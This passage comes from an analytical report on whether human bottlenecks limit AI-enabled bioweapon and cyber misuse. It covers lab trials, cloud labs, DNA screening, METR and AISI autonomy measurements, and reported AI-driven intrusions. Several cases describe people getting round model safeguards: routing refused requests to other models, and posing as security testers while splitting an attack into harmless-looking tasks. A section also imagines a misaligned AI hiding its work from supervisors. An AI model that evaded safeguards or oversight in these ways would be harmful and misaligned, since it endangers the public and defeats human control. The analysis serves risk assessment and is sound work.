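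### How unlike an attack the trials are

In some ways, success was easier in the trials than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and its volunteers did not have to work in secret. They also did the tasks separately, and some tasks were simpler than those in a real attack. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, hide the work and combine the tasks into one project, then handle a dangerous organism and find a way to spread it.

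In other ways the trials make the task too hard. The volunteers could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years. The volunteers were also paid an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and it is hard to know how their motivation compares with that of someone who wants to kill. A fanatic might practise much harder, but many of the disturbed people Amodei describes would probably have quit after a week.

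Nearly all the bench evidence comes from complete beginners, who may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Aum's lead biologist, who knew viruses but needed to grow bacteria, was such an expert. No published bench trial seems to have tested people like him. OpenAI's early study found larger gains among biologists than among students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

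The models also go out of date faster than researchers can publish. The Los Alamos paper appeared in December 2025 and tested o1, a model from the year before. Active Site's paper came out in February 2026, and its participants mostly used models that newer ones were already replacing before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

Safeguards make it harder to compare trial participants with real users. Active Site's volunteers used models without safety filters, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes extra safeguards that block certain biological tasks in the version for general use. Such safeguards may be less effective than they sound. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. However, that was in 2025, and some of these people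 may have had trouble without showing it.

### Does practical skill still hold novices back?

The best argument that human limits cap AI misuse is how badly Active Site's volunteers did under good conditions. Those given AI had a free laboratory, no need for secrecy, and models that could outscore virologists, yet 73 of the 77 failed to complete three harmless tasks. Without AI, 6.6% succeeded. Even if AI multiplied that rate by 2.62, the top of the confidence interval, only about 17% would succeed. Human limits were clearly a bottleneck for novices using mid-2025 models.

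The opposing case is mostly about the trend. The planning trials showed no detectable effect in 2024 but large effects a year later. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was slightly ahead at almost every step, and one of the biggest obstacles was bad advice, which newer models have at least partly corrected. That leaves the manual work, which people can learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that someone can pick up basic techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems.

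Those students usually have teachers, and they don't have to work in secret. Jia and colleagues also accept that expert judgment, such as diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented, takes years to acquire and is a barrier, but they argue that the simplest route to a biological weapon doesn't need it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that expert judgment is needed, at least for the ambitious weapons that states wanted. This disagreement matters more than the exact size of the uplift. If basic skills are enough, AI has already eased the bottleneck and will probably continue to. If a project needs expert judgment, the risk depends on when AI can supply that too, and the results on choosing the next experiment suggest that AI was still unreliable at this in the autumn of 2026.

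Lack of skill was never an absolute barrier, since five people with hardly any experience completed all three core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. A laboratory trial with current models would show whether many more people can now complete them, and Reflection has begun wet-laboratory trials for its more capable models.

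## Cloud laboratories, automated experiments and physical access

A cloud laboratory could in principle do the lab work for an attacker who lacks the skill to do it. Its robots pipette for remote customers, who need much less of the manual skill that novices lacked in the Active Site trial. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security still counted laboratory access as a hurdle for people seeking biological or chemical weapons. But it warned that cloud laboratories might let them develop parts of a weapon unnoticed, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). So far, few companies sell the service, and an attacker would have to explain the experiment to their staff.

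### From order to result

The customer describes an experiment in the laboratory's software, usually through a web browser. Staff check that the instruments can run it, prepare the chemicals and load the machines. Robots then measure out the liquids, and conveyor belts carry samples from one instrument to the next. Once programmed, an experiment can run by itself at any hour, as Ireland (2022) describes in *What are Cloud Labs?* Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the first such companies, puts the data into an online database and ships the samples back within days, according to the Neuroscience Information Framework's *Emerald Cloud Lab*. The company's standard experiments include microscopy, RNA extraction and tests for particular proteins.

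An attacker might use a cloud lab to get data or physical samples. Data could help him improve a pathogen, and *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a real risk. To get a weapon, he would need the lab to make something dangerous and ship it to him, and he would then have to spread it himself.

Cloud labs are much harder to use in practice than in theory. According to *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here* (Ireland, 2022), anyone with a laptop and a credit card could in theory use Emerald or its rival Strateos. A forum post counts only a handful of companies that take outside customers, mainly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks, and Strateos has been moving towards installing its software at clients' own sites. RAND listed 15 "cloud lab organizations" worldwide in 2025,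 but most seem to serve only their owners.

Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Aum Shinrikyo could have paid that, but most people acting alone could not. Each company also has its own language for specifying experiments. A new customer therefore has to work with the company's engineers to translate a procedure, check it against the instruments and fix errors, and the engineers will ask what the experiment is for.

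Because of this preparation, cloud laboratories are best suited to procedures that are repeated many times. Suppose it takes 100 hours to automate a procedure, and each automated run then saves one hour of manual work. Automation saves time overall only after 100 runs. A company that wants to test thousands of molecules would benefit, but someone who needs to do the procedure twice would finish sooner by hand. According to the forum post, much of the biology that could be used for harm involves unusual procedures with few repetitions, so cloud laboratories are poorly suited to it.

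The post presents contract research organizations, whose scientists do experiments for clients by hand, as a greater concern. Clients also get the scientists' tacit knowledge. But their experience may help the scientists notice that a client has a harmful purpose, so an attacker would have to deceive people who know more biology than he does.

He could also buy his own robot. A basic liquid-handling robot costs about $16,000, and an AI coding assistant can control it. But such robots work with a limited range of instruments, and he would still need to understand the biology and deal with hardware faults. The post suggests that he might have been better off learning to pipette by hand.

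### What GPT-5 did at Ginkgo

A language model directed laboratory equipment as early as 2023. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called Coscientist, which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the web, technical manuals and a liquid-handling robot. When they asked it to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction, it chose the ingredients and wrote the robot's code, and both reactions produced the intended substance. People carried the sample plates between machines but didn't make the decisions.

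OpenAI and Ginkgo later did something similar on a much larger scale. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six months of experiments on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the light.

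The project tested about 36,000 mixtures. The paper reports that GPT-5 designed 29,527 of them over six rounds, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, down from the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

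People still did a good deal of the work.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures | GPT-5, from a list of permitted ingredients |
| Checking that the machines could run a design | Software with rules that the team had set |
| Writing the machines' procedures | Ginkgo's staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | Ginkgo's staff |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring | Machines |
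| Interpreting results and proposing new ideas | GPT-5 |
| Correcting unreliable dispensing | Ginkgo's staff, after GPT-5 noted the variation |
| Testing the best mixtures in small tubes | Ginkgo's staff, by hand |

The machines did the searching, but the record came from tests that people did by hand. The same mixtures yielded much less protein in the small wells that the robots used, probably because the liquid got less oxygen there.

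It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model got internet access, a computer and the paper describing the previous record. But the staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Buntz (2026) credits both the staff and the model in the title of his article, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

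Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates reached the laboratory with basic design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left every well with nothing but two sugars. But the team had requested about twice as many designs as it needed because the software rejected some of them, and the error rate would have been higher without that filter.

The task suited automation about as well as any in biology, because every experiment was a variation on the same procedure and a machine could measure how well it had worked within about a day. Still, the results carried over only partly to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 more, six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. In a project made up of many different procedures, an AI would have far fewer chances to learn from its failures, and people would have more to set up.

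In *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), RAND tested eight models as agents on work closer to what an attacker might need. The models had to design pieces of DNA, operate a benchtop synthesizer (a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory) and write laboratory protocols. Performance varied, but all eight designed biologically coherent DNA in at least some attempts. This suggests that AI can do part of the work of turning a digital design into a physical sample. Someone would still have to own the machine, keep it supplied and use the DNA.

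### Who has to check the orders

Unlike the material for a nuclear weapon, synthetic DNA is cheap, and companies post it to customers. Making the poliovirus genome from scratch cost microbiologists $300,000 in 2002. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. The main barrier to an attacker obtaining this material is therefore the seller's willingness to refuse the order, which depends on rules that governments and companies can tighten or neglect.

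To screen an order, a DNA seller usually compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and finds out who the customer is. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers DNA orders the best place to intervene because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Companies began screening voluntarily after the poliovirus experiment (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

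On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the American DNA synthesis market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, check every order above a minimum length, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

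A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. Bills in both chambers could be the basis for one.

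*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes critics who see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

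Elsewhere the rules are often weaker. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* reports that screening in the European Economic Area is still largely voluntary and uneven. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

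*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would still get the order through 28% of the time. Sentinel therefore also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax.

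AI may erode this protection. Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents could make many current screening methods inadequate unless the methods are improved further, and that new laboratory techniques have also weakened them. They are optimistic about better screening but say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being effective. The argument from human limits needs a limit that AI leaves in place, so physical access in biology doesn't fit it very well if AI can help a buyer get past a seller's checks.

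Cloud laboratories and contract laboratories are less regulated than DNA sales. The forum post recommends that they check customers, any DNA involved and the proposed procedures, but says the standards and laws for such checks still need to be written. Sentinel has only just begun a programme on these businesses. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, says these laboratories also complicate export controls, presumably because a foreign customer can have an experiment done without importing any equipment.

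### Scientists who used Claude

AI companies can sometimes see who is trying to use their models for dangerous physical projects. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in biology. The users were working scientists, whose names, institutions and countries Anthropic withholds. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and their work could have supported either medicine or weapons, so these aren't established cases of misuse as defined here.

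One case began with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Civilian researchers apparently planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, but the developer of the researchers' platform arranged for other companies' models to answer what Claude refused. Claude later helped edit material from the project, which suggested to Anthropic that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

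Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mainly clerical help. Labels in the data suggested that the research group already had virus samples.

In a third case, someone had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application described planned experiments with live viruses and access to high-containment laboratories. Its stated aim was to identify which genes help such viruses evade immunity, and the proposed change would have weakened the virus.

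The remaining two researchers used Claude for computer work on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. One of them asked Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because the company built them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

In all three virus cases, the users had laboratory access, or appeared to, before they turned to Claude. Claude saved them time on planning, analysis and writing. It may also have helped a little with physical access, because scientists use grant applications to get money for staff and equipment, but this only helps people who could plausibly win a grant.

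### Weapons developers who used Claude

Anthropic's report also covers six cases involving conventional weapons. In four, the users developed weapons or weapons software, and Anthropic found that these users already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours it asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ended up with a working weapon.

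A small team of Russian freelancers developed software for a swarm of attack drones designed to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Two users in China worked on an anti-torpedo system and on software for planning attacks against air defences. Anthropic linked one user to a defence manufacturer and the other to military research institutions.

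The Yemeni case shows how AI can relieve a shortage of skilled people without removing the physical work. Someone still had to build each rocket, take it to a test site and launch it. A simulation can reduce the number of test launches. The group had built one that didn't depend on Claude, but the failed test suggests that it could not fully replace real launches.

In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for ways round European export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude helped find intermediaries and draft enquiries, and together with other software it automated much of a purchasing clerk's routine work. Each request looked ordinary, which made the activity hard to detect. This case more clearly challenges the idea that AI does not extend people's physical reach, although the manager already had an import network and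 customers in the Russian government and defence industry.

The sixth user, a Chinese defence analyst, collected public information about foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers.

These cases are a poor sample of everyone who might want to do harm. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and several were discovered partly through attempts to get around its regional restrictions. A novice who asked for help with a weapon, was refused and gave up would be unlikely to appear among them. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

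Still, they fit the pattern in the laboratory evidence. AI was most useful to people who already had a laboratory, a rocket or a supply network, and nobody in Anthropic's cases started with no physical resources and used AI to build a working weapon. Physical access seems to remain a serious obstacle for individuals and small groups without an institution behind them. It is a much smaller obstacle for armed groups, states and scientists, who can use AI for the parts of the work they find slow or expensive.

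### A misaligned AI as the customer

A misaligned AI could place the same orders as a human attacker. *The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud‐Based Laboratories* (Murugan, 2025) expects AI systems to run cloud laboratories with growing independence from human oversight, and to get some results in weeks that would take human scientists years. To open an account, a misaligned AI would need money and a convincing identity. It would then face the same questions from staff and the same screening of its DNA orders as a human attacker.

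Limited physical access therefore constrains both misuse and misalignment risk, so it gives little support to the claim that only misuse is capped. If cloud laboratories became cheap and flexible and screened their customers poorly, the limits on both risks would loosen.

A misaligned AI might have an advantage if it already worked for a laboratory, because it wouldn't have to pass as a customer. Ginkgo's machines ran hundreds of GPT-5's designs, within limits that people had set. The software would have rejected any ingredient that wasn't on the permitted list, regardless of why GPT-5 had included it. But GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additions to the list, and the staff bought the ones they could find.

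## Tests of how long AI agents can work without people

GPT-5 needed Ginkgo's staff to load the machines, but a lot of work, including most hacking, happens entirely on computers. How much of that work an AI agent can do without people depends largely on how long a job it can handle before making a mistake it can't fix. The best agents now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week, but they do much worse at work that calls for judgment.

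### Measuring autonomy in human time

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. METR gives an agent a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do many of the same tasks as fast as they can. An agent's 50% horizon is how long a skilled professional would take to do a task that the agent is expected to complete on half of its attempts.

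METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent can run unsupervised. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. By this standard, swindling a thousand strangers is many short tasks, while breaking into a company's network can be a single long one.

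Success also becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends on the success rate one asks for. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. METR's curve can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^β,

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, H the 50% horizon, and β a number that sets how fast success falls off. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81, which gives these chances:

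| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain. METR (2026) found that using other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. For a model with GPT-5's figures, changes that large would give a 50% horizon of 89 minutes and an 80% horizon of 50 minutes.

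An agent needs to be even more reliable to complete a chain of tasks. If an operation consists of ten 25-minute tasks that must all succeed, an agent with an 80% chance of success at each has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of finishing. To finish the whole operation 80% of the time, it would have to succeed at each task about 98% of the time. A person could instead check every result and order one more try after each failure, which would raise the success rate to 96% per task and the chance of finishing to 0.96^10, or about 66%. But that person would have to check ten results per operation, so their attention would still be a bottleneck.

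This calculation wrongly treats failures as independent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third. An attacker who learned which tasks fell into each group could avoid a lot of supervision by not checking the ones it always solves and not retrying the ones it always fails.

### A working week of software

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes. The 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had been doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January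 2026 she predicted the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too conservative.

She was right to revise it. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 200, the length of the invented network intrusion, in a little over eight months.

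The exact horizons are uncertain. To find an agent's upper limit, testers need tasks that it fails, and they were running out of such tasks for the best agents. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. At the time, METR's test suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

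The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

But even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be bigger advances than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

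### Cyber tasks and simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs similar tests for hacking, using 80% horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model puts the later figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

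The test was also almost too easy for these two models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five. They did this even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

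AISI also has two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

A success rate of three in ten could be enough for an attacker with many possible victims. But the agents started with a foothold inside the networks, which were small and had nobody defending them. AISI is now adding active defences. Until it has those results, reports of real attacks are the better guide to how agents perform against defenders.

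### Work that needs judgment

Most of these tests have answers that a computer can check, which also makes it easier to train models on similar tasks. METR's November update included some work of a different kind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest by its own index, on tasks from its staff's ordinary work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

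AI companies see similar unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizon expected from benchmark scores. He puts the expected 80% horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

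The 12 minutes and the 46% can both be right, because success can fall off slowly as tasks get longer. An agent might fail one in five short jobs and still finish nearly half of those that take an afternoon. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to treat test horizons as forecasts of what an agent will do in a messy setting such as an office or a victim's network.

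### How much people still do at AI companies

In April 2026 Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). But in October Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

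The two figures are compatible, because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of it. The 88% counts every change that involved a person, however little time they spent on it. If steering a change takes five minutes and making it used to take four hours, an engineer could produce up to 48 times as many changes while still being involved in every one. Google also has reasons to keep engineers involved that a criminal lacks, such as the risk of breaking a product that millions of people use. So the 88% is evidence that people still make many of the decisions, but weak evidence that they limit how much gets done.

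METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured people's time more directly. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

The companies disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's account of a METR study. But outsiders can't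 check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

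### The same skill in different hands

An agent that can get through AISI's 32-step network could do so for a criminal or for its own ends. Longer time horizons are therefore evidence of growing misalignment risk only if they are also evidence of growing misuse risk. They also support the argument that the human role is shrinking.

For now, AI agents' poor judgment probably holds back a misaligned AI more than a human misuser. A criminal can choose the victim, notice when the agent is stuck and correct it. A misaligned AI has to do this alone, and it may have to hide what it is doing from its human supervisors. Human involvement therefore helps the attack here, contrary to the argument from human limits. This advantage will shrink as agents' judgment improves.

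### Who gets the strongest models

The argument from human limits is stronger when it concerns access to models. Companies increasingly keep their best hacking models away from the general public, at least at first. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders without its usual restrictions on hacking, and planned to release it to other customers later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). A criminal who can't get around such limits on access has to use a weaker model, most likely an open-weight one.

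The best open-weight model that AISI had tested by mid-2026, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a misuser with that lag would have a horizon 36% to 55% as long as the best one, which is a real handicap but not a fixed limit.

A misaligned AI inside an AI company wouldn't have this handicap, because it could be the strongest model. It would also have far more computing power than most criminals can afford. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. These agents change the company's own code and monitor its training runs, so a misaligned one would already have access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. CSIS notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test at OpenAI.

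The access gap gives misaligned AI a head start in capability, but misusers can reach the same level some months later, and this lag has been getting shorter. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

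## What people still did in AI-enabled cyberattacks, 2023 to 2026

In attacks reported in 2023 and 2024, hackers used AI mainly for help with text and code. By late 2026, AI agents were doing most of the work in some reported intrusions, while people chose the victims, approved a few steps and decided what to do with the stolen data. These tasks take so little time that one person can attack dozens of organizations.

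The table lists the main cases by the date companies made them public. Labels that begin with GTG are Anthropic's names for groups it has caught misusing its models. The last column gives the human bottleneck that AI seems to have eased most.

| Made public | Attacker | Scale | Work done by AI | Work left to people | Bottleneck eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Five groups linked to states | Unknown | Translation, research, help with code and deceptive emails | The intrusions themselves | Skill, slightly |
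| August 2025 | An extortionist | At least 17 organizations | Much of the hacking and sorting of data | Directing the work throughout | Skill and numbers |
| November 2025 | GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached | 80 to 90% of "tactical" work | Choosing targets, approving major steps, checking results | Attention |
| July 2026 | A Chinese hacker using DeepSeek | Over 460 targets, three confirmed breaches | Searching for targets and trying to break in | Customizing the agent, giving it a task, some manual attacks | Attention, with little success |
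| September 2026 | GTG-20006, Russian spies | More than 20 organizations | Running deceptive email campaigns, rewriting malware | Choosing each target, improving the agents' instructions | Attention |
| September 2026 | GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group | About 50 organizations | Reconnaissance, a round-the-clock search for software flaws | Developing the tools, some intrusions | Skill and attention |
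| September 2026 | GTG-50029, one hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Reconnaissance, programming, vetting of findings | Choosing targets, publishing the data | Skill and numbers |
| 16 November 2026 | Russian-speaking hackers | Undisclosed | Everything from finding a flaw to launching the attack | Setting up the system | Attention |
| 24 November 2026 | Attackers in more than ten campaigns | Six sectors, including government | Most of the work after the first break-in | First access, objectives, strategic decisions | Attention |

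### Help with text and code

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used AI models to translate documents, look up public information, fix code and draft phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening dangerous files. OpenAI thought its models gave the groups only limited help.

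This kind of help can't multiply attacks by much. If a hacker spends a fifth of his time on writing and debugging, an AI that does both instantly lets him carry out at most 25% more attacks. The help can still matter to someone who lacks a particular skill, such as a hacker who writes poor English.

AI continued to play this supporting role for some time. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported the first malware that called on a language model while running, but described the practice as "still nascent". For the last quarter of 2025, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mostly describes productivity gains for hackers who used AI to study targets, deceive people and develop malware.

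In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. Claude did much of the hacking and helped work out how much money to demand, so the criminal needed fewer skilled partners. The criminal still had to supervise Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a later Anthropic report, describes people in this case as "very much in the loop".

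### What "80 to 90%" counts

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Software the group had developed then split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and combined the results.

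Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting data, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". It inferred both figures from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, but doesn't explain how it converted these into percentages. The 80 to 90% excludes choosing the victims and apparently also developing the software. It also excludes what happened afterwards, when the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

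We also can't work out from the percentages how many attacks the group could have run. Two examples in the report suggest that AI multiplied people's output by more than five to ten times, the most that would be possible if people had to do 10 to 20% of the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on it. Taking the upper figures, ten hours of work by Claude needed half an hour from a person, a 20-fold difference. A person would probably have taken longer than Claude to do the same work, which would make the time saved even greater.

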